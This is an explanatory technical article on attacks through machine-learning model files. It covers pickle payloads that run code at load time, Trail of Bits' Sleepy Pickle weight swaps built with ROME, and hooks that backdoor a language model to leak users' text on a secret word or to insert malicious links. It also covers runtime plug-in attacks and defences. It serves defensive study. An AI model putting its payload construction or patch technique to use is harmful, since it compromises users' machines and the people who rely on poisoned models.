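# Attacks that run code or swap weights when an AI model is loaded, and how to guard against them

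## What a model file contains and when it can run code

Most users of a trained machine-learning model get it as a file, which its makers upload to a *model hub*, a public site for publishing and downloading models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Some model files contain instructions that run when the user loads the file, so downloading a model is often more like installing a program than downloading a photograph. An attacker can use those instructions to take over the user's computer, or to change the model in memory so that the model that runs differs from the one on disk.

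Many users do not expect that loading a model can run code from its file. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, warns that people may wrongly trust a model because they load it with a trusted library and assume that only the library's own code will run.

### Weights, architecture and code

The core of a model is its *weights*, the numbers that training has adjusted. A large language model has billions of weights, stored in multidimensional arrays called *tensors*. To turn an input into an output, a computer also needs the *architecture*, which specifies the arrays to multiply, the order of the steps and the functions in between. The documentation of ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, gives the example of a linear regression, *y = xa + c*. The weights are *a* and *c*, and the architecture is the rule "multiply *x*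 by *a*, then add *c*". One can draw that rule as a *computational graph*, a network of *operators* through which data flows. Here the operators are one matrix multiplication and one addition.

Some models also need Python code. Early neural networks used standard layers, so a short configuration file could describe the whole architecture. Siddiq and colleagues point out that recent language models often have new components that the standard libraries don't support, such as an unusual way of encoding word positions. Developers upload Python files with the weights of these models so that users don't have to rebuild the architecture by hand. In the widely used `transformers` library, a user accepts those files by turning on the setting `trust_remote_code`. The library then imports the files from the model's repository and runs them with the same privileges as any other Python program the user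 starts.

*Serialisation* means turning a model's objects in memory into bytes to store or send, and *deserialisation* means rebuilding the objects from those bytes. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) describe how a framework loads a model: it reads the file, rebuilds the model's structure, restores the weights and returns a model ready for use. The second step needs the most care because rebuilding an arbitrary object can mean calling functions, and in some formats the file determines which functions.

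A file in Python's built-in serialisation format, *pickle*, is a small program that Python runs to rebuild the saved objects. According to Python's documentation, pickle saves a function by its name, without the function's code. A malicious pickle file can therefore name an ordinary function already on the victim's computer and supply arguments chosen by the attacker. Python calls the function when it loads the file, so the file need not contain anything that looks like malware. Python's maintainers tell users to unpickle only data they trust.

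A model file is rarely a bare pickle stream, though. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loading of a pickle-based model into three stages. The framework locates the pickle streams inside the file, Python's pickle interpreter executes them, and the resulting objects form the model. Frameworks may pack the streams in ZIP or TAR archives or compress them. Anyone inspecting the file must find the same streams as the framework, but the results of the two searches sometimes differ.

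### Code or data, whole model or weights only

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies model formats by how they represent the model and by what the file contains. A *code-based* format serialises Python objects directly, as pickle does, while a *data-based* format describes the model's structure declaratively, for instance in JSON, a plain text format for structured data. A *self-contained* file has everything needed to restore the model with a single loading call. Other files hold only the weights or only the configuration, and the user must get the rest elsewhere.

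The table classifies six common formats by both distinctions. In the table, Protocol Buffers is a compact binary format for storing structured data, and HDF5 is a format for storing large arrays.

| Format | What it holds | Code or data | Whole model or weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch checkpoint | Pickle stream and tensors in a ZIP archive | Code | Either, depending on what the author saved |
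| Keras (`.keras`) | ZIP archive with a JSON configuration, HDF5 weights and metadata | Data, plus code if the model has certain custom layers | Whole model |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Directory with a graph in Protocol Buffers, weights and optional extra files | Data, though the graph is itself a program | Whole model |
| ONNX | Graph and weights in Protocol Buffers | Data | Whole model |
| safetensors | JSON header and raw numbers | Data | Weights only |
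| GGUF | Metadata, the architecture's name and tensors | Data | Weights and settings; the executing software supplies the architecture |

PyTorch is harder to classify than the other formats in the table because its safety depends on a loader setting. A PyTorch file can hold just the `state_dict`, a dictionary of weights, which PyTorch recommends, or the entire model object. Since version 2.6, the loading function has by default accepted only tensors, simple types and the few functions needed to rebuild them, and it imports nothing else while it reads the file. Digregorio and colleagues therefore count PyTorch as weights-only with this setting on and as self-contained with it off. PyTorch's notes recommend turning the restriction off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model, which lets the pickle program in the file run without that restriction. The file extension does not show whether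 a file holds only weights or a whole model. Even with the stricter default, the page for *torch.load* warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

Ali and Case list GGUF among the weights-only formats, whereas the specification from ggml, the project behind the format, describes a single file with all the information needed to load a model. Both descriptions make sense because the file records the model's type, such as `llama`, and its dimensions, but the program that runs it must already have code for that type.

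A format listed as "data" in the table is not necessarily safe. A SavedModel contains no Python code, yet TensorFlow's developers write in their security policy that models are programs, and that a user who loads an untrusted graph should assume it can execute arbitrary code, because TensorFlow's built-in operators are powerful enough to do so. Keras's JSON configuration specifies which Python objects the loader should build, so safety depends on how strictly the loader checks each one. Digregorio and colleagues found several ways past those checks, and when they reported one, Google's security team replied that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code."

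ONNX is less exposed because its models normally use a fixed list of mathematical operators. Digregorio and colleagues judge arbitrary code execution unlikely in ONNX models. However, the format also permits *custom operators*, which third parties supply and whose code lies outside the ONNX standard. ONNX (2026) says in its August security statement that it aims for memory-safe parsing of untrusted files but validates models only on a best-effort basis.

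Weights-only files remove the most direct danger. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes a format that holds only numerical tensors, so a loader has no instructions to follow. The user still needs the architecture's code, and Digregorio and colleagues observe that copying it from the same unknown publisher brings back the original risk. Even restored values can do harm if a program uses them carelessly. TensorFlow's policy gives the example of a program that builds a file path from a text value in a checkpoint, which lets whoever wrote the checkpoint redirect what the program reads or writes.

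### Three moments at which an attacker can act

The attacker's instructions, or *payload*, can run while a library loads the file, while the computer executes the model's graph, or inside the software that executes it.

An attack during loading does its harm before the model makes any predictions, and it needs no particular input. Loading a pickle file without restrictions runs any payload it contains, even if the user only wants to see what is in the file. Python files that accompany the weights also run during loading if the user has allowed them.

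The second opportunity comes when the model receives an input and its graph executes. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 302*, an entry in the security vendor's catalogue of threats to models, distinguishes this case from code that runs at load time. An attacker may put a legitimate operator for reading or writing files in the graph for a malicious purpose, and the model can still appear to load normally. Ali and Case add that malicious code may run only on a specific input, so a few test predictions are weak evidence that a model is safe. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) counts training as a further phase of exposure, because people who download a model often continue to train it on their own data.

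The third place is the *runtime*, the software that executes a model, such as ONNX Runtime or NVIDIA's TensorRT. Runtimes accept *plug-ins*, third-party code that adds operators, optimisations or support for particular chips. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that this openness is hard to avoid because no single runtime can support every accelerator by itself. They also argue that plug-ins need direct access to tensor memory because copying the data across a protective boundary would be too slow. They built a malicious plug-in that reads tensors as they pass through and alters them when chosen conditions hold.

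What a plug-in can access depends on the runtime. During training in ONNX Runtime, it can access the weights and the gradients, which determine how the weights change. A TensorRT plug-in receives only the input tensors declared for its own operator. In either case, the model file the victim downloaded can be clean, so inspecting it more closely won't reveal the attack. Switching to safetensors prevents most problems during loading but doesn't stop attacks through plug-ins.

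### Taking over the computer or changing the model

Attackers have two aims, which harm different people. One is *remote code execution*, running the attacker's code on someone else's computer to control it. In 2026, Ali and Case found a model on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell, a payload that connects out to the attacker and gives them a command line on the victim's computer. It went undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times when they caught it. The victim is whoever loads the file, and the attacker gains access to whatever the loading program can reach, including private files and stored passwords.

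The other aim is to corrupt the model and so harm the people who rely on it, who never handle the file and have no way to inspect it. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrates a technique the firm named Sleepy Pickle. While the file loads, the payload either edits some of the weights in memory (a *load-time weight swap*) or installs a *hook*, code that replaces or wraps one of the model's functions. Either method can plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the firm's demonstrations, one altered model gave dangerous medical advice, and another recorded what its users typed and released the record to anyone who submitted a secret word.

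Trail of Bits also explains why an attacker might prefer to target the model rather than the computer. A payload that targets the computer lands in an environment the attacker has never seen, where isolation, limited privileges and firewalls may stop it from doing much. A payload that targets the model already runs in the same process, and its effects leave through the model's normal answers, which no firewall can block without disabling the product. Running an untrusted model in a sealed container with no network access is therefore a good defence against a reverse shell, but it does almost nothing to prevent a weight swap.

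An attacker could also openly publish a model with bad weights. No foreign code runs in that case, so tools that search for code have nothing to find. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone can test the altered weights, and victims must choose to download that model.

### Who the attacker is, and how the file arrives

In all these cases, the attacker controls a file or package that the victim loads and has no other access. Digregorio and colleagues (2025) specify that the attacker cannot log in to the victim's machine, change its configuration or choose the flags used to load the model. The payload starts with the privileges of the program that loads it, so it can do more if the user runs everything as administrator. Ali and Case assume that the attacker also understands the public *scanners*, which inspect a model file without loading it, and can test a malicious file against them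 in private until it passes. A scanner's record on old attacks therefore tends to overstate how well it will do against a new one.

The most obvious route for an attack is a public hub. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a good model, changes the accompanying code and uploads the result as an improved version. Hijacking a respected maintainer's account works even better, because the download counts and trusted-author badge reassure victims. Users' trust in hubs also helps attackers. In a small survey by Digregorio and colleagues (2025), 39 of 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable loading from a hub with built-in scanners.

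An attacker can also alter the file on its way to the victim, through a compromised mirror or proxy, or replace a cached copy. The original on the hub remains clean, so its page and scan results do not show the tampering. Later loads reuse a poisoned cached copy without any network traffic.

Files also arrive privately, by email or shared storage, from an insider or someone posing as a colleague, and no hub has scanned them. Trail of Bits also lists an attacker who has already broken into the system and then tampers with its models, but that attacker has more access than the one described above.

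Attackers usually get into the runtime through packages. They can publish a plug-in with a name very similar to that of a genuine one, or compromise a genuine package that many people already install. Rahaman and colleagues cite the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, and the compromise of LiteLLM, a Python package for working with language models, as evidence that attackers get into such dependencies. A signature on a package authenticates what the user installed but does not show what that code does to tensors once it runs.

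An attacker can also use one of these routes to open another. According to Rahaman and colleagues, a pickle file can carry a malicious runtime plug-in as its payload. Trail of Bits notes that any pickle file in an organisation's supply chain, even one that isn't a model, can corrupt the models that a program loads alongside it. A team that checks its model files carefully is therefore still exposed if it loads a small preprocessing object in pickle format from the same unknown source.

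## Reading a pickle file instruction by instruction

Python's standard *pickletools* module lists the instructions in a pickle file without executing them, so its manual page recommends it for files from untrusted sources. The command is `python -m pickletools model.pkl`. A nearly identical command, `python -m pickle model.pkl`, loads the file, which runs any payload inside, and displays the resulting object.

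### A stack, a memo and a stream of instructions

The *pickle machine* is the interpreter inside Python that executes pickle files. Each instruction, or *opcode*, takes up one byte, and some are followed by an argument. Doyensec's *Reversing Pickles with r2pickledec* (2023) counts 68 opcodes. The machine keeps objects on a *stack* and in a *memo*. Most opcodes put objects on top of the stack or take them off the top. The memo is a numbered store for objects that the program may need again, for instance when two parts of a model share one array. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches `STOP`. The loader then returns the object on top of the stack.

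The pickle machine can do little by itself. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, according to the comments in the `pickletools` source code. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article on machine-learning pickles, adds that the machine keeps instructions apart from data, so a pickle program cannot rewrite itself. The danger comes from a few opcodes that import and call ordinary Python functions, which have none of these limits.

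The pickle format has six versions, called protocols and numbered 0 to 5. New protocols add opcodes and never remove old ones, so there are several ways to write the same operation. The examples below use protocol 2, the default in the PyTorch 1.12 source code.

### A dictionary of weights, step by step

Suppose that the weights of the linear regression *y = xa + c* are *a* = 2 and *c* = 1, and that a developer keeps them in the Python dictionary `{'a': 2.0, 'c': 1.0}`. Saving it with protocol 2 produces 42 bytes, which `pickletools` lists as follows:

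```
    0: \x80 PROTO      2
    2: }    EMPTY_DICT
    3: q    BINPUT     0
    5: (    MARK
    6: X        BINUNICODE 'a'
   12: q        BINPUT     1
   14: G        BINFLOAT   2.0
   23: X        BINUNICODE 'c'
   29: q        BINPUT     2
   31: G        BINFLOAT   1.0
   40: u        SETITEMS   (MARK at 5)
   41: .    STOP
highest protocol among opcodes = 2
```

Each line gives the opcode's position in the file, the byte that encodes it, its name and any argument. The table shows how the stack and the memo change as the same program runs, with the top of the stack on the right.

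| Instruction | Stack afterwards | Change to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| `PROTO 2` | empty | |
| `EMPTY_DICT` | `{}` | |
| `BINPUT 0` | `{}` | slot 0 holds the dictionary |
| `MARK` | `{}`, mark | |
| `BINUNICODE 'a'` | `{}`, mark, `'a'` | |
| `BINPUT 1` | `{}`, mark, `'a'` | slot 1 holds `'a'` |
| `BINFLOAT 2.0` | `{}`, mark, `'a'`, `2.0` | |
| `BINUNICODE 'c'` | `{}`, mark, `'a'`, `2.0`, `'c'` | |
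| `BINPUT 2` | `{}`, mark, `'a'`, `2.0`, `'c'` | slot 2 holds `'c'` |
| `BINFLOAT 1.0` | `{}`, mark, `'a'`, `2.0`, `'c'`, `1.0` | |
| `SETITEMS` | `{'a': 2.0, 'c': 1.0}` | |
| `STOP` | empty; the loader returns the dictionary | |

`MARK` puts a placeholder on the stack, and `SETITEMS` takes everything above the placeholder as keys and values for the dictionary below it. Nothing in this program reads the memo, so the three `BINPUT` instructions have no effect on the result. `pickletools.optimize` deletes such instructions, which makes a long listing easier to read.

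This program is harmless. It creates a dictionary, two strings and two numbers, and it imports nothing.

### How an object names the function that rebuilds it

Pickle has dedicated opcodes for Python's basic types. For an instance of an ordinary class, it saves the name of the class and the instance's attributes. When loading the file, Python creates an empty instance, usually without running the class's set-up method `__init__`, and then restores the attributes.

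Some objects need more than that. Python's manual gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle can't save an open file, so the class saves the file's name and the current line number. When someone loads the object, the class's `__setstate__` method reopens the file and reads forward to that line. Even a harmless pickle can therefore open files during loading.

A class can take full control of how its objects are rebuilt by defining a method called `__reduce__`, which Python runs when it *saves* an object. The method normally returns a *callable* (a function or class that Python can call) and a tuple of arguments. Python writes the callable's name, the arguments and an instruction to make the call into the file. On loading, the pickle machine makes the call and uses the return value as the rebuilt object. `__reduce__` can also return state to restore, items to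 append to a list and key-value pairs to add to a dictionary.

Legitimate models need this method because a tensor is not one of Python's basic types. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a simplified model library in which the tensor class's `__reduce__` method names a function that reads weights from a file and supplies the filename as the function's argument. A loader that made no function calls could not rebuild that tensor.

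The pickle format doesn't restrict which callable `__reduce__` may name, so an attacker can choose one unrelated to rebuilding an object. In *Dangerous Pickles*, Sangaline (2017) first tried to hide a message in the `__setstate__` method of a new class. The message appeared when the same session loaded the file, but loading failed wherever the class was undefined, because pickle had saved only the class's name. Sangaline then used Python's built-in `eval`, which runs a Python expression given as text, and the file worked without the class.

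### The opcodes that import, call and alter

Qin and colleagues sort the security-sensitive opcodes into three groups: those that import something, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. The table lists the main ones.

| Group | Opcode | Takes from the stack | Puts back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | `GLOBAL` | Nothing; it reads a module name and an object name from the file | The imported function, class or other object |
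| Import | `STACK_GLOBAL` | A module name and an object name, both strings | The imported function, class or other object |
| Invoke | `REDUCE` | A callable and a tuple of arguments | Whatever the call returns |
| Invoke | `NEWOBJ` | A class and a tuple of arguments | A new instance, made by the class's `__new__` method |
| Invoke | `BUILD` | An object and its saved state | The same object with its state restored |
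| Alter | `SETITEM` | A dictionary, a key and a value | The same dictionary with the new entry |
| Alter | `APPEND` | A list and a value | The same list with the value at the end |

Importing a module can do harm even if the pickle never calls anything in it, because Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports the module. Trail of Bits therefore treats `GLOBAL` as dangerous even without `REDUCE`. A pickle can import any module that Python can normally find, even if the program loading the pickle hasn't already imported it.

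`BUILD` calls the object's `__setstate__` method if it has one. Otherwise, it writes the saved values directly into the object's attributes.

`SETITEM` and `APPEND` are harmless when they fill a dictionary or list that the pickle program has just created. Qin and colleagues warn that a program can also import an existing object, such as a table that Python itself uses, and change its contents. The change remains in the process after loading ends, even if the program has called nothing suspicious.

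### Adding a call to `print`

Five more instructions, placed between `PROTO` and `EMPTY_DICT`, make the example file call a function. The function here is `print`, which only displays text.

| Position | Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `GLOBAL 'builtins print'` | `print` |
| 18 | `BINUNICODE 'loading'` | `print`, `'loading'` |
| 30 | `TUPLE1` | `print`, `('loading',)` |
| 31 | `REDUCE` | `None` |
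| 32 | `POP` | empty |

`TUPLE1` wraps the text in a tuple, because `REDUCE` needs its arguments in that form. `REDUCE` then calls `print`, which displays "loading" on the screen. `print` returns Python's empty value, `None`, which `POP` discards. The stack is empty again, and the original program continues as before, 31 bytes further into the file.

The loader returns `{'a': 2.0, 'c': 1.0}`, as it did for the original file, so code that checks the returned dictionary finds nothing wrong. Such a check also runs too late, because `REDUCE` calls `print` before the machine reaches `STOP`. If the end of the file were damaged, the loader would still print "loading" before stopping with an error.

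Remote code execution works the same way, with a different function and argument. The example in Python's manual calls a function that passes a command to the operating system, though that command only prints a greeting. Trail of Bits points out that a pickle can also import Python's `exec` function and give it a whole Python program as text. That program can contain loops and conditions, so the pickle machine's lack of them doesn't limit the attacker.

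### Public warnings since the early 2000s

Python's developers knew about this danger long before anyone shared neural networks as pickle files. The *Security* page of the Python 2.2 manual advised against unpickling data of dubious origin, and that version refused to call functions during unpickling unless someone had marked them as safe. In January 2003, Python's creator proposed removing this safeguard, writing that "Attempting to unpickle pickles from an untrusted source is insane" (van Rossum, 2003, *new features for 2.3?*). Python's developers replaced the safeguard with a warning in version 2.3. According to the proposal they adopted, nobody had audited the code thoroughly enough to show that it worked, and known bugs made it easy to get around.

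*Sour Pickles* (Slaviero, 2011), presented at the Black Hat security conference, gave the first detailed account of how attackers could exploit the pickle format. Slaviero had met developers who did not know of the problem or did not believe that anyone could alter their stored pickles. The paper covers files from a malicious sender, files changed by an attacker in transit and files changed in storage, and all three cases apply to models.

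In 2021, Trail of Bits brought the problem to the attention of machine-learning users and released Fickling, a tool that works out what each pickle instruction would do without running it, then prints an equivalent Python program. In a demonstration, the firm used Fickling to insert a call that prints "Hello World!" into a pickled list. Loading the altered file displayed the greeting and returned the original list. In Fickling's translation of the file, the inserted call appeared on its own line above the list, where it was easy to see.

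The firm also altered a PyTorch model so that loading it listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. It warned that a payload could modify the model itself, an idea it later developed as Sleepy Pickle, and could be written to do so only at certain times or on certain computers. Testing the model on a computer the payload didn't target would not reveal the change.

Trail of Bits reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. They replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for establishing where a model came from. PyTorch made its restricted loader the default about four years later.

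### Which part of a PyTorch checkpoint to read

Running `pickletools` directly on a modern PyTorch checkpoint gives an error because the file is a ZIP archive and the pickle program is one of the entries inside. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes this layout, the default since version 1.6.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| `data.pkl` | The pickle program for the saved object, without the tensors' raw numbers |
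| `data/0`, `data/1` and so on | The raw numbers, with one file for each block of storage |
| `byteorder` | The order of the bytes within each number |
| `version` | A version number for the loader |

The entry to inspect is `data.pkl`. A reader can extract it with any ZIP tool and list its instructions with `python -m pickletools -a data.pkl`, where `-a` adds a short explanation to each line. The files under `data/` contain only numbers, which the loader does not execute.

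The pickle program connects to the raw numbers through *persistent IDs*, which are references to objects outside the pickle. For each ordinary tensor, the program imports a PyTorch function that rebuilds tensors, then supplies the tensor's shape, a persistent ID for the block of storage that holds its data, and a few other details. `REDUCE` calls the function with these arguments. Because most of the data is stored outside the pickle, a checkpoint of many gigabytes can have a pickle program well under a megabyte.

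A comparison between a checkpoint and a trusted copy must cover the whole archive, because `data.pkl` determines which block of numbers becomes which tensor. If two blocks are the same size, swapping their references in that file changes the model without changing any of the numbers under `data/`.

Some PyTorch files have a different layout. Versions before 1.6 wrote pickle programs without a ZIP archive, and current versions can still do so through a setting. Tensors from certain devices, including Google's XLA accelerators, are stored in the pickle as NumPy arrays, so the `data/` folder may be missing. PyTorch's TorchScript format, which saves a whole model, also uses a ZIP archive and often the same `.pt` extension. The serialisation notes that Debian distributes with PyTorch show that such an archive contains two pickle files, `data.pkl` and `constants.pkl`, and a folder of code. Anyone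 inspecting an archive should therefore list all its entries first and check every pickle among them.

### What to look for

The imports are the most useful part of a listing. A plain dictionary of PyTorch weights needs only the functions that rebuild tensors, the storage types, and `OrderedDict`, a standard Python dictionary type. Functions that run system commands, evaluate text as code, open network connections or delete files should not appear. PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` function lists the imports that its restricted loader would refuse, without loading the file. PyTorch's documentation warns that this function misses types that the pickle program creates while it runs.

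A `GLOBAL` line shows the module and the name together. `STACK_GLOBAL`, which newer protocols use, has no argument, so the reader must find the module and name strings that the program put on the stack earlier. These strings may be far apart or come from the memo. Searching the file for the name of a dangerous function is less reliable than following the stack.

A benign checkpoint contains at least one `REDUCE` for every tensor, so the opcode by itself is no cause for alarm. Files without tensors can also contain calls. For example, the `pickletools` source shows the disassembly of a small list that contains three bytes of data. Protocol 0 has no opcode for bytes, so the pickle program imports Python's text-encoding function and calls it to recreate them. For each `REDUCE`, the reader should identify the function and its arguments.

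A call whose result the program immediately discards, as in the `print` example, deserves a closer look because the program made it only for its side effects. But Python's own pickler also emits `POP`, the instruction that discards the result, when it saves a tuple that contains itself. Changes to an imported object are more suspicious, because rebuilding weights doesn't require them.

### Where reading by hand fails

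The first difficulty is the length of the listing. Each tensor in a PyTorch checkpoint takes roughly thirty instructions, so a model with 300 tensors produces about ten thousand lines. Almost all are routine, and an attacker needs only five or so. Filtering for the opcodes in the table above helps, and automatic scanners do this kind of work much faster, but a filter also removes the strings and memo entries needed to interpret those opcodes.

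A listing may also be incomplete. `pickletools` stops at the first `STOP`. Python's loader stops there too, but a framework can call the loader again to read the next program in the same file. PyTorch's old format works like this, and the first program in such a file contains only a fixed number that identifies the format. Running `pickletools` once would therefore show that number and none of the model. A pickle can also be nested inside another as a block of bytes, which the outer program passes to a function that loads it. The outer listing shows the inner pickle only as bytes, so the reader must extract it and list its instructions separately.

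Slaviero found that `pickletools` is stricter than the loader, so a file it rejects with an error may still load and run its payload. A user who gets such an error should not load the file.

Some functions are safe or dangerous depending on their arguments. Python's `getattr` fetches a named attribute from any object. Qin and colleagues found legitimate image-recognition models that use it to rebuild their components, but an attacker can use it to obtain a dangerous function without importing that function by name. The extension opcodes, `EXT1`, `EXT2` and `EXT4`, are even harder to interpret. They import an object by its number in a registry inside Python, which an earlier instruction may have changed. The listing shows the number, so the reader has to work out which object it referred to at that point.

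A library function named in a pickle can behave differently depending on which version of the library the user has installed. Kellas and colleagues ran into this problem with a popular model for finding names in English text, which Hugging Face's scanner had marked as needing attention. To confirm that the model was harmless, they reviewed its pickle operations and then read the source code of `flair`, the library that had produced it. They judged this too much work for every user to repeat for every model.

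## How a pickle file swaps a model's weights during loading

The `print` call in the last example did not change the weights. Sleepy Pickle, an attack that Trail of Bits published in June 2024, changes the model object right after the pickle program rebuilds it. A follow-up article described Sticky Pickle, a variant that spreads to later copies of the model.

### How the payload reaches the model

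The attacker starts with a pickle file that contains a genuine, working model and uses a tool such as Fickling to add a payload. When the victim loads the file, four things happen:

1. The pickle machine rebuilds the genuine model with its original weights.
2. The added instructions call the payload and pass it the model as an argument.
3. The payload alters the model in memory and returns it.
4. The loader gives the altered model to the victim's program.

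The small file from the previous section stores *a* = 2 and *c* = 1 for the linear regression *y = xa + c*. Suppose a payload sets *c* to 3 during loading. The running model then gives 11 for *x* = 4, instead of the 9 that the weights in the file would give. The file still contains *c* = 1, and the loader reports no error because every instruction ran correctly.

Searching the listing for calls whose results the program discards, as it did with `print`, would miss this payload because its call returns the model itself. A better clue is the call's argument, which is a complete model whose tensors are already in place. A call that rebuilds a tensor takes a shape and a storage reference instead.

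The attack works only if the loader will call the payload. PyTorch's restricted loader would block that call, so the attack still threatens users who run older versions of PyTorch, turn the restriction off or use other libraries that load pickle files without restrictions.

### Altered weights: false medical advice from GPT-2 XL

Random changes to weights usually just make a model worse, so an attacker who wants a particular false answer must find a change that produces it without altering the model's other behaviour. Trail of Bits did this with a modified version of Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method for changing a single fact in a language model. The firm computed a change that would make GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, say that drinking bleach cures the flu. It then took the unaltered model's pickle file and appended a payload that applied the change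 during loading.

ROME came out of research into where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as one about which city the Space Needle is in. When they scrambled the subject's name, the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored parts of the model's internal computation to see which ones brought the answer back. At the last word of the subject's name, restoring the feed-forward modules in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the attention modules, which carry information between words, recovered 1.6 percentage points.

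Each feed-forward module ends by multiplying a vector by a weight matrix *W*. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a lookup table. A vector *k*, the *key*, represents the subject, and the product *Wk* represents what the module retrieves about that subject. To change a fact, ROME looks for a new matrix that returns a chosen vector *t* for the key *k* and disturbs the results for other keys as little as possible. The solution is:

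*W′* = *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *v* = *C*⁻¹*k* and *u* = (*t* − *Wk*) / (*v*ᵀ*k*)

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse makes the change affect the most common ones less. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + *u*(*v*ᵀ*k*), which equals the intended result *t*. The product *uv*ᵀ is a matrix the same size as *W*, in which each entry is one number from *u* multiplied by one number from *v*. Such a matrix has *rank one*, which gives the method its name.

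As a two-by-two example, let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. To make the key (1, 0) return (3, 1), the formula gives *u* = (2, 1) and *v* = (1, 0). The new matrix returns (3, 1) for that key and still returns (0, 1) for the unrelated key (0, 1). For the key (1, 1), which partly resembles the edited one, the result changes from (1, 1) to (3, 2). This change is useful when the similar key comes from a paraphrase of the same question, but it causes errors when the key belongs to a different subject.

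Finding *k* and *t* takes most of the work. ROME computes *k* by averaging the module's internal values over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a *t* that makes the model give the new answer without changing much else about how it describes the subject. An attacker can do all this on their own copy of a public model, so the victim's computer only needs to add the finished patch.

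Meng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. After editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new statement, lowered this figure to 40.4%.

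ROME is therefore precise, though it disturbs neighbouring facts a little. Fifteen volunteers also found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited by a constrained form of fine-tuning. Each edit changes a single fact in one direction, so teaching the model that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't teach it that a famous landmark in Paris is the Space Needle.

Trail of Bits says that its patch left GPT-2 XL's other knowledge intact, but it published no such scores for its modified method. The claim rests mainly on earlier tests of ROME. The demonstration is stronger evidence that a pickle file can deliver a weight patch, since the payload can apply a patch that the attacker computed by any method.

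### Ten million weights from 32 kilobytes

The pickle file has to contain the patch. Trail of Bits reports that changing only a small subset of the weights can keep the added data below 0.1% of the file's size. The firm did not publish its calculation, so the arithmetic here is an independent estimate based on the model's dimensions.

A configuration file for a GPT-2 XL derivative on Hugging Face sets the vectors passed between layers to 1,600 numbers and leaves the inner size of the feed-forward modules at its default. Modular's *Step 01*, a tutorial on configuring GPT-2, gives that default as four times the outer size, or 6,400. The matrix that ROME edits therefore has 6,400 × 1,600 = 10,240,000 weights, while the vectors *u* and *v* together have 6,400 + 1,600 = 8,000 numbers. Hugging Face's *gpt2-xl* page lists the PyTorch file at 6.43 GB.

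| What the payload carries | Numbers | Size at 4 bytes per number | Share of the 6.43 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole altered matrix | 10,240,000 | 41 MB | 0.64% |
| The vectors *u* and *v* | 8,000 | 32 kB | 0.0005% |

A limit of 0.1% would be 6.4 MB. The whole matrix is more than six times that size, which suggests that the firm's payload carried the patch in a more compact form. The two vectors would take up about 1/200 of the limit. A real payload also needs the code that multiplies them and adds the result to *W*, and storing the numbers as text would take several times the space, but the total would still be far below 6.4 MB.

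With two vectors totaling 8,000 numbers, the payload can alter about 10 million weights, or 0.7% of the model, in one of its 48 layers. The addition won't be visible in the file size shown on a hub page, because "6.43 GB" is rounded to the nearest 10 MB, about 300 times the size of the two vectors.

The percentage is less impressive against a scanner, though, because scanners read the pickle program and can skip the raw numbers. That program is usually so small that an extra 32 kB in it is noticeable.

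### Hooked functions: stolen text and false links

The other target is the model's code. Python lets a running program replace a function on an existing object, so a payload can install a hook around the model's *inference function*, which takes an input and produces the answer. The hook can call the original function, so the model works as well as before, and can also copy or change the text going in and out.

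In its second demonstration, Trail of Bits used a hook to make the model release its users' text to anyone who submitted a secret word. The firm had in mind products that summarise business documents and meeting recordings. An attacker with an ordinary account could wait for other customers to use such a product, then submit a document containing the secret word and read those customers' data in the "summary".

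The third demonstration targeted tools that summarise web pages. The hook added malicious links to the summaries, and users might follow these links because they trusted the tool. A more careful attacker could match each link to the page's address and content. If the product displays summaries as web content that can include scripts, the hook could also insert a script, which the user's browser would run.

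Hooks are easier to prepare than weight edits because the attacker doesn't need to know how the model stores a fact or compute a patch for its particular weights. The same hook can also work on any model with the same kind of inference function. A file that holds a whole model object gives the hook a function to attach to. A checkpoint of weights is only a dictionary, so to hook a model built from one, the payload would have to alter the library's code elsewhere in the running program. Checks for hooks should therefore cover the library's functions as well as the model's own.

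Firewalls can't stop this theft because the data leaves in the model's normal answers, but the product can check those answers. A length limit on summaries would reduce how much data one request can extract. A web summariser can remove every link that is absent from the original page and display the rest of the summary as plain text, which stops inserted scripts from running. In Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models*, David Brauchler of the security company NCC Group similarly advised building the application so that a misbehaving model cannot harm its users. These measures work best in a separate process, because the payload could hook any check that runs alongside the model.

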